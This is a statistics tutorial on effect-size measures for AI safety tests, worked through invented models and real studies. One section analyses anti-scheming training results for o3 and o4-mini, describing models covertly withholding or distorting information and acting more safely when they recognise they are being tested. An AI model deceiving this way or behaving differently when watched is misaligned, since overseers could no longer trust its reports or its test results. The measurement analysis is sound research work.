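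The last column uses a pooled standard deviation, which combines the variation in both conditions. When the conditions have equal numbers of batches, it is the square root of the average of the two variances. For Model A, that is √((5 + 2.5)/2) = 1.94. *Introduction to Case-Specific Effect Sizes* recommends pooling if the observations vary equally in both phases and using only the baseline standard deviation if they don't. It also warns that equal variation is doubtful for frequencies and percentages, because their spread tends to depend on their mean.

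If a batch contains k independent trials with an unsafe rate of p, the expected variance of the unsafe count is k × p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50%. An intervention that changes the unsafe rate will therefore usually change the variance too. Model C's expected variance rises from 1.8 at an unsafe rate of 90% to 4.2 at 70%, while Model A's falls from 4.55 at 65% to 3.75 at 25%. This is why pooling lowers Model C's SMD and raises Model A's.

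One reason to use the baseline standard deviation is that an intervention can't alter it. Pooling the two conditions uses twice as much data, and sometimes gives an effect size when the baseline alone can't. *Introduction to Case-Specific Effect Sizes* describes Stephen, a child in a study of a speech-generating device, whose baseline scores were all zero. His baseline standard deviation is therefore zero and can't be used as a divisor, but the pooled one can be, as long as his later scores varied. Pooling doesn't help with Model D, because its counts didn't vary within either condition.

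By the same formula, random variation alone should produce baseline standard deviations of about 2.13 for Model A, 1.40 for Model B and 1.34 for Model C with 20 trials per batch. The observed values are 2.24, 1.30 and 1.41. These denominators therefore contain almost no information beyond the baseline unsafe rate and the number of trials per batch, and the SMD grows if the analyst chooses larger batches. A child's scores, by contrast, also vary with sleep, mood and the day's events.

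The formula can also give different SMDs for equal changes in percentage points. With batches of 20 and the expected standard deviations, a fall from 60% to 40% has an SMD of 1.83 and a fall from 90% to 70% has an SMD of 2.98, although both prevent the same number of unsafe responses.

### Hedges's correction

A standard deviation calculated from five batches is imprecise, and this makes the SMD too large on average, because underestimating the standard deviation raises the SMD more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. Suppose the mean change is 6 and the true standard deviation is 2, so the true SMD is 3. If the estimated standard deviation were 1 half the time and 3 the other half, the SMD would be 6 or 2 equally often, for an average of 4.

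Larry Hedges published a correction in 1981. The analyst multiplies the SMD by a factor J that depends on the degrees of freedom, x, which measure how much information the standard deviation rests on. Pustejovsky, Hedges and Shadish, in *Design-Comparable Effect Sizes in Multiple Baseline Designs*, use this approximation:

J(x) = 1 − 3/(4x − 1)

For a baseline standard deviation, x is the number of baseline batches minus one. Five batches give J = 1 − 3/15 = 0.80, so the correction reduces the estimate by a fifth. The corrected SMDs are 2.86 for Model A, 0.86 for Model B and 2.26 for Model C. With 20 baseline batches, J is 0.96, so the correction makes little difference. A pooled standard deviation from five batches per condition has eight degrees of freedom, which gives J = 0.90. An SMD from a small test is hard to interpret unless the researchers report whether they applied the correction.

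The correction removes bias on average (assuming normally distributed observations), but the estimate remains imprecise. With m baseline batches, n intervention batches and an uncorrected SMD of d, an approximate standard error is:

SE = J × √(1/m + v/n + d²/(2(m − 1)))

Here v is the intervention variance divided by the baseline variance. The terms 1/m and v/n come from uncertainty about the means, and the last term comes from uncertainty about the standard deviation. The standard errors are 1.10 for Model A, 0.52 for Model B and 0.96 for Model C. For Model A, the last term accounts for 1.6 of the 1.9 under the square root, so most of the uncertainty comes from the standard deviation.

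Two standard errors either side of the estimate give an interval of about 0.7 to 5.1 for Model A and 0.3 to 4.2 for Model C. These intervals overlap too much to show which model responded more. Yet the unsafe rate fell by 40 percentage points for Model A and 20 for Model C, and the difference between those falls is more than twice its standard error. Standardising loses precision that the 200 trials on each model provided.

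### Near-constant baselines and Cohen's benchmarks

A small standard deviation can produce a very large SMD. Suppose Model C's baseline counts had been 18, 18, 18, 18 and 17 instead of 18, 20, 16, 18 and 18. The unsafe rate would fall from 89% to 70%, a slightly smaller drop than before, but the baseline standard deviation would be only 0.45 and the SMD would rise from 2.83 to 8.50. *Introduction to Case-Specific Effect Sizes* notes that values like this can conflict with what a reader sees on the graph and can be outliers in a meta-analysis.

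For unsafe counts, this happens mainly near the ceiling, because a model that is nearly always unsafe has a small spread and a mean that can fall a long way. A model near the floor also has a small spread, but its mean can't fall far. If Model D had given one unsafe response in its 100 baseline trials and none with the instruction, its SMD would have been 0.2/0.45 = 0.45.

The SMD is undefined when a model gives no unsafe responses at baseline, which can happen by chance. A model whose true unsafe rate is 1% has a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of giving no unsafe responses in 100 baseline trials. So the analysis can easily include one of two equally safe models and exclude the other.

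Readers often judge an SMD by the benchmarks that the psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested for comparing groups: 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. These benchmarks don't apply to within-case SMDs. In a comparison of two groups of people, the standard deviation includes the differences between people, which are often large. The within-case standard deviation leaves out differences between cases, so the same change gives a much larger SMD.

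Even Model B's corrected SMD of 0.86 is large by Cohen's benchmarks, although the instruction prevented only seven unsafe responses in 100 trials. Model C's effect would be huge, but it still gives unsafe responses 70% of the time. A large SMD also doesn't show that the intervention caused the change. Denny's within-case SMD is 1.23 (95% CI 0.18 to 2.28), but the student's writing scores were already climbing during baseline.

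### Paired and unpaired standard deviations

Safety researchers often run the same prompts in both conditions. They can then calculate the change in score for each prompt and divide the mean change by the standard deviation of those changes, which gives a paired SMD, written d_z. An unpaired SMD divides the same mean change by the standard deviation of the scores themselves.

If scores vary equally in both conditions and r is the correlation between a prompt's two scores, then:

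d_z = d / √(2(1 − r))

The two measures, d and d_z, are equal when r is 0.5, and d_z is smaller when r is below 0.5. When r is 0.9, which could happen if hard prompts stay hard with or without the intervention, d_z is 2.2 times as large as d.

Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to improve how a Gemini model interviews psychiatric patients, with penalties for unsafe conduct such as missing signs of a crisis. They compared the trained model with the original on 60 scenarios. Psychiatrists played the patients, and other psychiatrists scored the transcripts from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had produced them. The average score was 2.32 for the original model and 3.04 for the trained model.

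On the same data, the paired SMD was 0.77 and the unpaired SMD was 0.97. These values imply a correlation of only about 0.2 between the two scores for a scenario. Schmidgall and colleagues attribute the smaller paired value to having different psychiatrists grade the two transcripts in each pair. Disagreements between graders added noise to the differences. If the same psychiatrist had graded both transcripts, the correlation might have been higher and the paired SMD might have been the larger of the two, with no change in the model.

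Both numbers are correct. The paired SMD (d_z) describes how consistent the improvement was across scenarios, while the unpaired SMD (d) describes how large it was compared with the usual spread of interview scores. A meta-analyst who compares one study's d_z with another's d will find a difference even if the interventions worked equally well. Because Schmidgall and colleagues trained only one model, their sixty scenarios can't show how the training would work on others.

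The method of scoring can matter even more. When the researchers replaced the human patients with simulated ones and the human graders with a language model, d_z was 2.11, compared with 0.71 for a similar set of psychiatrists' ratings. The gain may have been larger in simulation, the automated scores may have been less noisy, or both. The SMD alone can't separate these explanations. Schmidgall and colleagues concluded that simulation can't be used to estimate the size of the difference between two models.

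The ratings of discomfort in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* show how much the denominator can vary from model to model. Each model gave a rating when it used the tool that promised relief and another at its next step, and the paper gives two sets of SMDs for the same ratings:

| Model | Uses of the tool | Mean change in rating | SMD across uses | SMD across runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
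| GPT-5.1 | 64 | −0.38 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31 | −1.48 | 2.96 | 3.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | −1.52 | 1.22 | 1.94 |
| Grok 4 | 159 | −1.38 | 0.60 | 3.41 |

Stefan Szeider, who ran the study, attributes GPT-5.1's low SMD to a floor effect. That can't explain the differences among the other three models, whose ratings all fell by about 1.4 or 1.5 points while their SMDs ranged from 0.60 to 2.96. Dividing each change by its SMD gives standard deviations of roughly 0.5 for Claude, 1.2 for Gemini and 2.3 for Grok. Claude's response was therefore much more consistent than Grok's but hardly any larger.

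For the last column, Szeider first averaged the changes within each of a model's ten runs. Grok used the tool about 16 times per run, so its averages varied much less than its individual changes. Its SMD rose from 0.60 to 3.41, which moved it from third place to first. Which model the tool's description seems to have affected most therefore depends on the column a reader looks at.

For outcomes that are simply safe or unsafe, there is a standardised measure that doesn't require batches. Schmidgall and colleagues use it for their yes-or-no ratings. It is called Cohen's h, and for a baseline rate p and an intervention rate q it is:

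h = 2 arcsin(√p) − 2 arcsin(√q)

The arcsine stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that random variation in h is about the same size whatever the rate. For moderate changes, h is roughly the change in the rate divided by the standard deviation of a single trial. The value of h is 0.83 for Model A, 0.27 for Model B, 0.52 for Model C and 0 for Model D. Unlike the within-case SMD, h is defined for Model D and doesn't depend on how the analyst divides the trials into batches.

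### The between-case SMD

Researchers developed the between-case SMD to make single-case studies comparable with group experiments. According to the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, reviews of teaching practices often left out single-case research because it had no common metric with group studies. Hedges, Pustejovsky and Shadish proposed a measure for reversal designs in *A standardized mean difference effect size for single case designs* (2012) and extended it to multiple-baseline designs in *A standardized mean difference effect size for multiple baseline designs* (2013). Later work by Pustejovsky and colleagues allows for trends and for effects that vary from case to case.

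The measure is designed to estimate the SMD that a between-groups experiment would find with the same population, intervention and outcome. For AI models, the researcher would draw a large random sample from some population of models, give the instruction to a random half, and run one batch on every model. The SMD would be the difference between the group means divided by the standard deviation across the models without the instruction. That standard deviation would include both random variation between batches and lasting differences between models.

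To estimate it from a few cases, the analyst uses a two-level statistical model. (Pustejovsky and colleagues also include terms for trends and for correlation between successive observations, which a safety test with fresh conversations in random order can usually omit.) Level one describes the batches of a single AI model i:

unsafe count in a batch = bᵢ − cᵢ × (1 with the instruction, 0 without) + random error

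Here bᵢ is the AI model's true baseline average and cᵢ is the reduction that the instruction causes. The random error has variance σ². Level two describes how AI models differ. The baseline averages bᵢ vary around a population mean with variance τ², and the reductions cᵢ have a population mean of γ. The between-case SMD is then:

δ = γ / √(τ² + σ²)

The reductions may vary between models, but this variation doesn't enter the denominator, because the control group in the imagined experiment never receives the instruction.

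Analysts normally estimate the variances with restricted maximum likelihood, a standard method in statistical software. For the invented data, a rough calculation by hand is enough:

1. The mean reduction across the four models is (8 + 1.4 + 4 + 0)/4 = 3.35.
2. The mean baseline variance within models, σ², is (5 + 1.7 + 2 + 0)/4 = 2.18.
3. The baseline means are 13, 2.2, 18 and 0, and their variance is 74.09. Some of this is noise, because each mean comes from only five batches. Subtracting 2.18/5 leaves τ² = 73.66.
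4. The between-case SMD is 3.35/√(73.66 + 2.18) = 3.35/8.71 = 0.38.

Hedges's correction matters here too, and running more batches barely reduces it, because nearly all the variance is between models and four models provide only about three degrees of freedom for estimating that variance. The correction factor is about 0.74, which lowers the estimate to 0.28.

### Why the two versions differ so much

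The mean of the three within-case SMDs is 2.49 before correction, more than six times the between-case value of 0.38. A small part of the gap comes from Model D, which lowers the mean reduction in the between-case calculation but has no within-case SMD. Dividing that mean reduction, 3.35, by the typical spread within models (the square root of 2.18, or 1.47) would still give 2.27. The rest of the gap comes from dividing by the total standard deviation of 8.71 instead, which also includes differences between models. Those differences make up 97% of the total variance.

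An SMD of 0.38 therefore means that the instruction changes the average model's unsafe rate modestly compared with how much the models' rates differed beforehand. That could interest a regulator who wants to know whether the instruction would make a mixed group of models noticeably safer, but it's of little use to the developer of Model A, whose unsafe rate fell from 65% to 25%. *Introduction to Design-Comparable Effect Sizes*, a chapter of the same guide for education researchers, acknowledges that a single average for each outcome can hide differences between cases.

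Estimating the between-case SMD requires at least three cases, according to the chapter. When differences between models dominate, two models give about one degree of freedom. The correction formula then gives J(1) = 1 − 3/3 = 0, so the corrected estimate would be zero whatever the data were. A researcher running a safety test on two models therefore can't use this measure, however many trials they run.

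Pustejovsky and colleagues tested their estimator on simulated studies with three to six cases and 8 or 16 observations per case. When effects varied between cases, the bias of the uncorrected estimate reached 36% with three cases and 24% with four. The correction reduced the bias to less than 7.3% with three cases and less than 4.9% with four. They considered this small enough for meta-analysis, particularly with four or more cases.

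Those simulations used normally distributed data with equal variance in every case and condition, and unsafe counts meet neither assumption near the ends of the scale. *Introduction to Design-Comparable Effect Sizes* gives the example of a study in which Ota and DuPaul used maths software to reduce off-task behaviour in three students with attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. The baseline data were fairly symmetrical, with a skewness of 0.15 (a normal distribution has 0). During the intervention, many observations were near 0% and the skewness rose to 1.86. The chapter cites evidence that simple versions of the method tolerate moderate departures from normality, but says that researchers don't yet know how large a departure is too large.

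In the invented data, within-model variance is such a small part of the total that a slight error in estimating it would hardly change the result. A more serious problem is that a model's baseline rate limits how much it can improve. Model D can't improve at all, and Model B can improve by at most 11 percentage points. Pustejovsky and colleagues didn't vary the correlation between baseline levels and effects in these simulations, so their reassuring results may not carry over to safety tests, where some correlation is almost unavoidable.

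### Which population of models?

The between-case SMD also requires a population from which the cases come. A study of seven-year-olds who struggle with writing has a reasonably clear one. For AI models, the population could be every released model, the most widely used models, or the models a particular company is considering. Each population has a different spread of baseline unsafe rates, and therefore a different δ for the same instruction.

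Leaving Model D out of the invented test would raise the between-case SMD from 0.38 to 0.54. If the researcher had picked four models that all started at Model A's unsafe rate and responded as Model A did, the variance between models would be zero, and the between-case SMD would equal Model A's within-case value of 3.58. A researcher who tests only models known to misbehave will tend to get a larger effect size than one who tests a mixed group, partly because those models are more alike.

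The problem also exists in research on people, but it can be milder. *Introduction to Design-Comparable Effect Sizes* compares two writing studies with three students each. The standard deviation of the students' baseline averages was 3.4 in one study and 7.3 in the other. The average gains were 10.7 and 9.6 correct word sequences, and the between-case SMDs were 0.96 and 0.83, so the SMDs kept the ranking and approximate ratio of the gains. Apparently each child's scores varied so much from session to session that differences between the children mattered less. In the invented test, unsafe counts vary little within each model compared with the differences between models, so the choice of models has almost its full effect on the denominator.

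Safety researchers also rarely choose models at random. They tend to pick popular or easily accessible ones, and several may come from the same developer, like the three versions of Claude in *SWAY*. If related models have similar unsafe rates, a test of them will underestimate the spread in a broader population and overstate δ.

The between-case SMD is less needed in AI safety than in education, because researchers can usually run both conditions on every model. If the true effect were 0.38, an experiment that gave the instruction to one group of models and withheld it from another would need about 110 models per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Few researchers would choose that design when they can see a clear change by comparing each of four models with itself. The main reason to put single-case results on the same scale as group experiments is to combine the two, and that reason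 doesn't apply without a body of group experiments.

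## Differences, ratios and odds ratios of unsafe rates

An unsafe rate has a clear meaning, so analysts don't need to convert it into standard deviations. They can subtract one unsafe rate from another, divide one by the other, or compare their odds. Medical statisticians have argued over these options for decades, because many clinical trials also have only two possible outcomes, such as dead or alive. Pustejovsky (2015), in *Measurement-comparable effect sizes for single-case studies of free-operant behavior*, proposed measures of this kind for single-case research, where observers record similar behaviour by different procedures and need comparable results.

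In the formulas below, p and q are again the baseline and intervention unsafe rates, and N is the number of trials in each condition, which is 100 for the invented models. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Model | Unsafe rate | Risk difference | Log response ratio, unsafe rate | Log response ratio, safe rate | Log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% to 25% | 40 points (6.4) | −0.96 (0.19) | 0.76 (0.15) | −1.72 (0.31) |
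| B | 11% to 4% | 7 points (3.7) | −1.01 (0.57) | 0.08 (0.04) | −1.09 (0.60) |
| C | 90% to 70% | 20 points (5.5) | −0.25 (0.07) | 1.10 (0.34) | −1.35 (0.40) |
| D | 0% to 0% | 0 points | undefined | 0.00 | undefined |

### Risk difference

The risk difference is the baseline unsafe rate minus the rate under the intervention:

RD = p − q

SE = √((p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / N)

Multiplying the risk difference by 1,000 gives the number of unsafe responses avoided per thousand uses, provided that real use resembles the test. That number is 400 for Model A, 70 for Model B and 200 for Model C. Dividing 1 by the risk difference gives the number of uses needed to avoid one unsafe response, which doctors call the number needed to treat. It is 2.5 for Model A, 14 for Model B and 5 for Model C. A developer who suspects that the instruction also makes a model refuse harmless requests would want the risk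 difference, because it can express the harms avoided and the harmless requests refused on the same scale.

The same difference in risk can matter more when the starting risk is low. *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024), a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for medical reviewers, compares a rise in risk from 58% to 60% with a rise from 1% to 3%. Both are rises of 2 percentage points, but the second triples the risk.

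A risk difference observed for one model may also be impossible for another. If Model B's unsafe rate fell by the 40 points observed for Model A, it would go from 11% to −29%.

### The log response ratio

The response ratio divides the intervention rate by the baseline rate, and analysts usually work with its natural logarithm:

LRR = ln(q / p)

SE = √((1 − p)/(Np) + (1 − q)/(Nq))

It measures the proportion of the behaviour that the intervention removed. To convert it into a percentage change:

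percentage change = (e^LRR − 1) × 100%

Model A's unsafe rate fell by 62%, Model B's by 64% and Model C's by 22%. Model B had the largest relative reduction but the smallest risk difference.

Taking the logarithm of the ratio makes rises and falls symmetric. A change from 65% to 25% is a fall of 62%, but the reverse change is a rise of 160%. On the log scale the two changes are −0.96 and 0.96, so they average to zero.

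Model B's lead over Model A is weak evidence that its unsafe rate really fell by more. The standard error of a log response ratio depends mostly on the number of unsafe responses, and Model B had only 11 and 4. An interval of two standard errors on either side of the estimate runs from an 88% reduction to a 13% increase for Model B, and from a 74% reduction to a 44% reduction for Model A.

The ratio also has a small-sample bias, which Pustejovsky and colleagues correct using the variation between batches. The corrected values are −0.95 for Model A and −0.94 for Model B, which reverses their order. Pustejovsky and colleagues also use this variation, instead of the formula above, to calculate the standard errors. These are 0.16, 0.54 and 0.06 for Models A, B and C, close to the values in the table.

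A response ratio requires a scale with a true zero, which the unsafe rate has but a rating from 1 to 7 doesn't. A fall from 4 to 2 on that rating looks like a halving, but numbering the same answers from 0 to 6 would make it a fall from 3 to 1, a reduction of two thirds.

### Counting safe responses instead

The analyst could equally well use the same trials and scores to compare the safe rates, which rose from 35% to 75% for Model A, from 89% to 96% for Model B and from 10% to 30% for Model C. These are relative increases of 114%, 8% and 200%, so Model C now gains the most and Model B the least.

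Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, warn that "there are, in fact, two risk ratios" and that they can give dramatically different summaries. Risk ratio is the medical name for a response ratio of this kind. Analysts may not notice the choice between the two when they use software. SingleCaseES has one version of the log response ratio for outcomes that should fall and another for outcomes that should rise. According to Pustejovsky and colleagues, the two versions differ only in sign for counts, but also in size for proportions. Model C's result in the "rise" version could therefore be 0.25 or 1.10, depending on whether the analyst entered the unsafe responses as a count (18) or a percentage (90%).

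Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, credits Sheps, a Canadian physician and biostatistician, with an argument for choosing between the ratios. In 1958 she asked whether researchers should count the living or the dead, and answered that it depends on the direction of the effect. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021) supports her with a model in which "switches" turn a treatment's effect on or off. Given certain assumptions about the switches, the ratio of risks should stay stable across settings if the treatment lowers the risk, and the ratio of survival rates should if it raises the risk.

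The argument also applies fairly easily to a safety instruction. Suppose the instruction takes effect in 60% of trials, whether or not the response would otherwise have been unsafe, and always prevents an unsafe response when it does. Every model's unsafe rate would then fall by 60% of its baseline. The safe rates would rise by very different proportions, from 10% to 64% for a model like C and from 89% to about 96% for a model like B.

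Models A and B fit this pattern quite well, but Model C doesn't, which would suggest the instruction takes effect less often in Model C. Real instructions may not work this neatly. Still, the argument is a reason to use the unsafe rate for interventions that prevent misbehaviour, and the safe rate for changes that cause it, such as fine-tuning on bad examples.

### The log odds ratio

The odds of unsafe behaviour are the number of unsafe responses divided by the number of safe ones. Model A's odds went from 65/35 = 1.86 to 25/75 = 0.33, so its odds ratio is 0.33/1.86 = 0.18. The log odds ratio is:

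LOR = ln[ (q / (1 − q)) / (p / (1 − p)) ]

SE = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

Here a, b, c and d are the four counts: unsafe and safe responses at baseline, and unsafe and safe responses under the intervention.

If the analyst counts safe responses instead of unsafe ones, the log odds ratio changes sign but keeps the same magnitude. Model C's changes from −1.35 to 1.35. The log odds ratio equals the log response ratio of the unsafe rate minus that of the safe rate, which for Model C is −0.25 − 1.10 = −1.35. Counting safe responses swaps the two terms, so the result is 1.10 − (−0.25) = 1.35.

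Applying an odds ratio also never gives a rate below 0% or above 100%. Model C's safe rate tripled, but tripling Model A's safe rate of 35% would give 105%. Applying Model C's odds ratio of 0.26 to Model A's baseline odds gives an unsafe rate of 33%, or a safe rate of 67%.

The main drawback of odds ratios is that hardly anyone thinks in odds. Higgins and colleagues say that published work quite commonly misreads odds ratios as risk ratios, which exaggerates the effect. A reader who made this mistake with Model C's odds ratio of 0.26 would think the instruction removed 74% of the unsafe responses, when it removed 22%. The mistake does little harm when the behaviour is rare. For example, misreading Model B's odds ratio of 0.34 gives a 66% reduction, close to the true figure of 64%.

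A less obvious drawback is that the odds ratio depends on how the researcher groups the prompts. Suppose an instruction lowers a model's unsafe rate from 90% to 50% on hard prompts and from 50% to 10% on easy ones. The odds of an unsafe response fall by a factor of nine in each group (from 9 to 1 on the hard prompts and from 1 to 1/9 on the easy ones), so the odds ratio is 0.11 for both. If the test has equal numbers of hard and easy prompts, the overall rate falls from 70% to 30%, and the odds ratio is 0.18. Two researchers with the same data would therefore report different effects if only one of them split the prompts by difficulty.

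The risk difference is 40 points in each group and overall. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023) show in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* that, of the usual measures, only the risk difference can separate a treatment's effect from the baseline both in subgroups and in the whole population, whatever the type of outcome.

### Percentage of goal obtained

Single-case researchers often have a target in mind, such as the level of behaviour that is typical of a child's classmates. The percentage of goal obtained, or PoGO, measures how far the intervention moved the outcome towards the target, g:

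PoGO = (q − p) / (g − p) × 100%

If the goal is zero unsafe behaviour, PoGO becomes (p − q)/p, which is the percentage reduction. It is 62% for Model A, 64% for Model B and 22% for Model C, and gives no information beyond the response ratio.

PoGO differs from the percentage reduction when the goal is an unsafe rate other than zero. If a developer would accept an unsafe rate of 5%, PoGO is 67% for Model A, 117% for Model B and 24% for Model C. Model B scores more than 100% because its unsafe rate fell below the goal. Model D, whose unsafe rate was always below the goal, scores 0%.

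The approximate standard error that Pustejovsky and colleagues give can be written for rates as:

SE = √(V + W + PoGO² × V) / |g − p|

V and W are the squared standard errors of the baseline and intervention rates, and PoGO is written as a proportion (0.62 rather than 62%). With a goal of zero, the standard errors of PoGO are 11 percentage points for Model A, 38 for Model B and 6 for Model C. Converting the standard errors of the log response ratio into percentage points gives 7, 21 and 6 instead.

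The PoGO formula gives larger values because it treats the top and bottom of the fraction as independent, even though the baseline rate appears in both. If chance makes the baseline rate too high, the fall and the distance to the goal are both too large, and the errors partly cancel. With a goal of zero, an analyst should take the standard error from the response ratio.

### Zero counts

Model D gave no unsafe responses in either condition. Its risk difference is zero, but the response ratio of its unsafe rate, its odds ratio and its PoGO with a goal of zero all require dividing by zero. If a model has some unsafe responses at baseline and none under the intervention, the percentage reduction is 100%, but the log response ratio and log odds ratio are both minus infinity. The log odds ratio also has no finite value if every response in either condition is unsafe.

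The standard error formula fails for Model D's risk difference, as it did for the model's unsafe rate. *PresenceBench* uses the Newcombe-Wilson method, which builds an interval for the difference from separate intervals for the two rates. The interval for Model D is about −3.7 to 3.7 percentage points, which rules out a large change in either direction.

Ratios become unreliable well before a count reaches zero. In *PresenceBench*, raters found 6 safety failures in 72 cases under the "correct-policy" condition and 1 in 72 under the unmodified condition. The risk ratio is 6, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.7 to about 50. The risk difference is 6.9 percentage points, with an interval from −0.6 to 15.7. The researchers rightly declined to claim that the "correct-policy" condition made the models less safe.

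Analysts usually handle zeros with a continuity correction, which adds 0.5 to each of the four counts. Suppose Model B's unsafe responses had fallen from 11 to 0. The correction changes these counts to 11.5 and 0.5, which gives a log response ratio of −3.14 and a reduction of 96%. There is no basis in the data for choosing 0.5 over another constant, yet adding 0.1 would make the reduction 99% and adding 1 would make it 92%.

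SingleCaseES instead replaces a mean of zero with a small value, which for these data amounts to half an unsafe response across all five batches. The log response ratio without bias correction is then −3.09, almost the same as when the analyst adds a half to each count, but the standard error is 0.48 rather than 1.44. A meta-analyst who weights results by their precision would therefore give Model B about nine times as much weight under the package's method.

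Deeks and colleagues say that adding a fixed half usually biases the estimate towards no difference and exaggerates its variance. It can also create an apparent effect where the data show none, if the conditions have different numbers of trials. If a researcher ran Model D 100 times without the instruction and 1,000 times with it, and never saw an unsafe response, the corrected rates would be 0.5/101 and 0.5/1,001, an apparent reduction of 90%. Sweeting and colleagues proposed a correction that avoids this by making the added amount proportional to the number of trials in each condition.

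These choices have affected medical reviews. *The impact of continuity correction methods in Cochrane reviews with single-zero trials* compared the fixed correction with methods that don't need one. In about 30% of the meta-analyses, the odds ratios differed by a factor of roughly 1.25 or more.

The correction is pointless when neither condition has an unsafe response. Model D's log response ratio would be 0 with a standard error of 2.0, compatible with anything from a 98% reduction to a 54-fold increase. Medical reviewers normally leave such studies out of a meta-analysis of ratios, and Higgins and colleagues call this entirely appropriate because the studies carry no information about relative effects. But the test did show that Model D's unsafe rate is low, which matters to anyone deciding whether to use it.

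The analyst also has to decide whether an observed zero means that the true rate is zero or just low. *Introduction to Case-Specific Effect Sizes* distinguishes a behaviour that a child can't yet perform from one that didn't happen to occur during the baseline sessions. A response ratio makes no sense if the true rate is zero, even with a correction, because there is nothing to reduce. If the true rate is low, a correction is at least an attempt to estimate a real quantity.

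An AI model's true unsafe rate can be zero. For example, a model without access to email can't leak a document by email. But when a model is able to misbehave and hasn't yet, it is usually safer to assume that it will do so rarely than that it never will. A model that gives an unsafe response once in 1,000 trials on average will probably give none in 100 trials, but it would give about 1,000 in a million uses.

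*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) addresses the same problem, that rare unsafe outputs emerge when people sample a model repeatedly. It presents a method for estimating how many responses a model can give to a prompt before one is unsafe. A researcher who stops before seeing an unsafe response knows only that the answer is larger than the number sampled, so the method is meant to give a reliable lower bound instead of an exact figure. For a model like D, estimating this bound seems a better use of effort than choosing between corrections.

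### The anti-scheming results

Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports a joint study with OpenAI of two models, o3 and o4-mini. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developer didn't intend. The researchers used covert actions as a stand-in for scheming, measuring how the models deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to their task. They trained both models to read and reason about a set of rules against deception before acting, then ran 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), these covered more than 180 environments.

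| Model | Covert-action rate | Risk difference | Percentage reduction | Log response ratio | Log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% to 0.4% | 12.6 points | 97% | −3.48 | −3.62 |
| o4-mini | 8.7% to 0.3% | 8.4 points | 97% | −3.37 | −3.46 |

The training prevented 126 covert actions per thousand trials in o3 and 84 in o4-mini, so the risk difference was 50% larger for o3. The response ratio was about the same for both models because the training removed nearly the same proportion of covert actions from each. The risk difference was larger for o3 only because o3 took covert actions more often before the training.

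OpenAI describes the result as roughly a 30-fold reduction. The published rates give 33-fold for o3 and 29-fold for o4-mini, but rounding could account for the difference. A rate reported as 0.4% could be between 0.35% and 0.45%, which puts o3's reduction between 29-fold and 37-fold. For o4-mini, the range is 25-fold to 35-fold. The two announcements don't report the number of trials behind each rate, so readers can't calculate standard errors, which would widen these ranges further.

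Ratios this close to zero also change a lot when the underlying rates change slightly. When the researchers gave the trained o4-mini further training in skills such as coding, its covert-action rate rose from 0.3% to 0.8%. Apollo Research calls this a slight degradation, and the increase is only half a percentage point, or 5 more covert actions per thousand trials. But the new rate is 2.7 times the old one, which cuts the overall reduction from 29-fold to 11-fold. The percentage of goal obtained falls less, from 97% to 91%.

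Part of the improvement may come from the models recognising that they are being tested. The share of trials in which they said so in their reasoning rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini, and further experiments on o3 showed that such reasoning makes covert actions less likely. Because risk differences can be added, we can roughly estimate how much this matters. If recognition affected behaviour only when a model put it into words, the increase could explain at most 2.2 of o3's 12.6 percentage points of improvement and 4.6 of o4-mini's 8.4. The true contribution could be larger, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

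OpenAI also tried the training on Chat Deception, an internal set of conversations that resemble real use. Deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, a drop of 17.2 points. This was a larger drop in points than either model showed on the covert-action tests, but a proportional reduction of only 55%. OpenAI writes that it doesn't fully understand why the reduction wasn't larger, which makes sense only if it is thinking in proportions. It also cautions that Chat Deception uses a different measurement method, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

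The risk differences from the covert-action tests are a poor guide to how many harms the training would prevent in ordinary use. The researchers put the models in situations where covert action would be useful, and such situations are presumably much rarer in practice. If a model took covert actions in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary conversations, the training couldn't prevent 126 per thousand. The proportional reduction might carry over better, but the Chat Deception result, even allowing for its different method, suggests that a developer shouldn't count on a 97% reduction.

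## How the testing procedure changes the indices

Two teams can give the same instruction to the same model, observe the same unsafe rates and still report very different effect sizes because one team used larger batches. Pustejovsky calls this procedural sensitivity. He argues that an effect size must be relatively insensitive to incidental features of a study, because otherwise readers can't tell a stronger intervention from a different way of measuring. Batch size is the simplest example, since simple algebra gives its exact influence. The grader, the choice of models and the timing of the trials are harder to deal with and can distort even the measures that batch size doesn't affect.

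### Batch size

Suppose Model A's true unsafe rates are 65% without the instruction and 25% with it, and its trials are independent. In batches of k trials, the average unsafe count drops from 0.65k to 0.25k, so the drop grows in proportion to k. The baseline standard deviation is √(k × 0.65 × 0.35), which grows only with the square root of k. Dividing the drop by the standard deviation gives:

SMD = k(p − q) / √(k × p(1 − p)) = √k × (p − q) / √(p(1 − p))

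For Model A this is 0.84 × √k, which gives an expected value of 3.75 for batches of 20. The value calculated earlier from its five baseline batches, 3.58, is close to that.

NAP also depends on batch size. Since Tau equals the risk difference on single trials, the formula for NAP there is:

NAP = 0.5 + (p − q)/2

That is 0.70 for Model A. In larger batches, the unsafe rate varies less by chance, so the baseline and intervention counts overlap less and NAP rises towards 1.

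| Trials per batch | Expected SMD | Expected NAP | Risk difference | Log response ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 40 points | −0.96 |
| 5 | 1.88 | 0.90 | 40 points | −0.96 |
| 20 | 3.75 | 1.00 | 40 points | −0.96 |
| 100 | 8.39 | 1.00 | 40 points | −0.96 |

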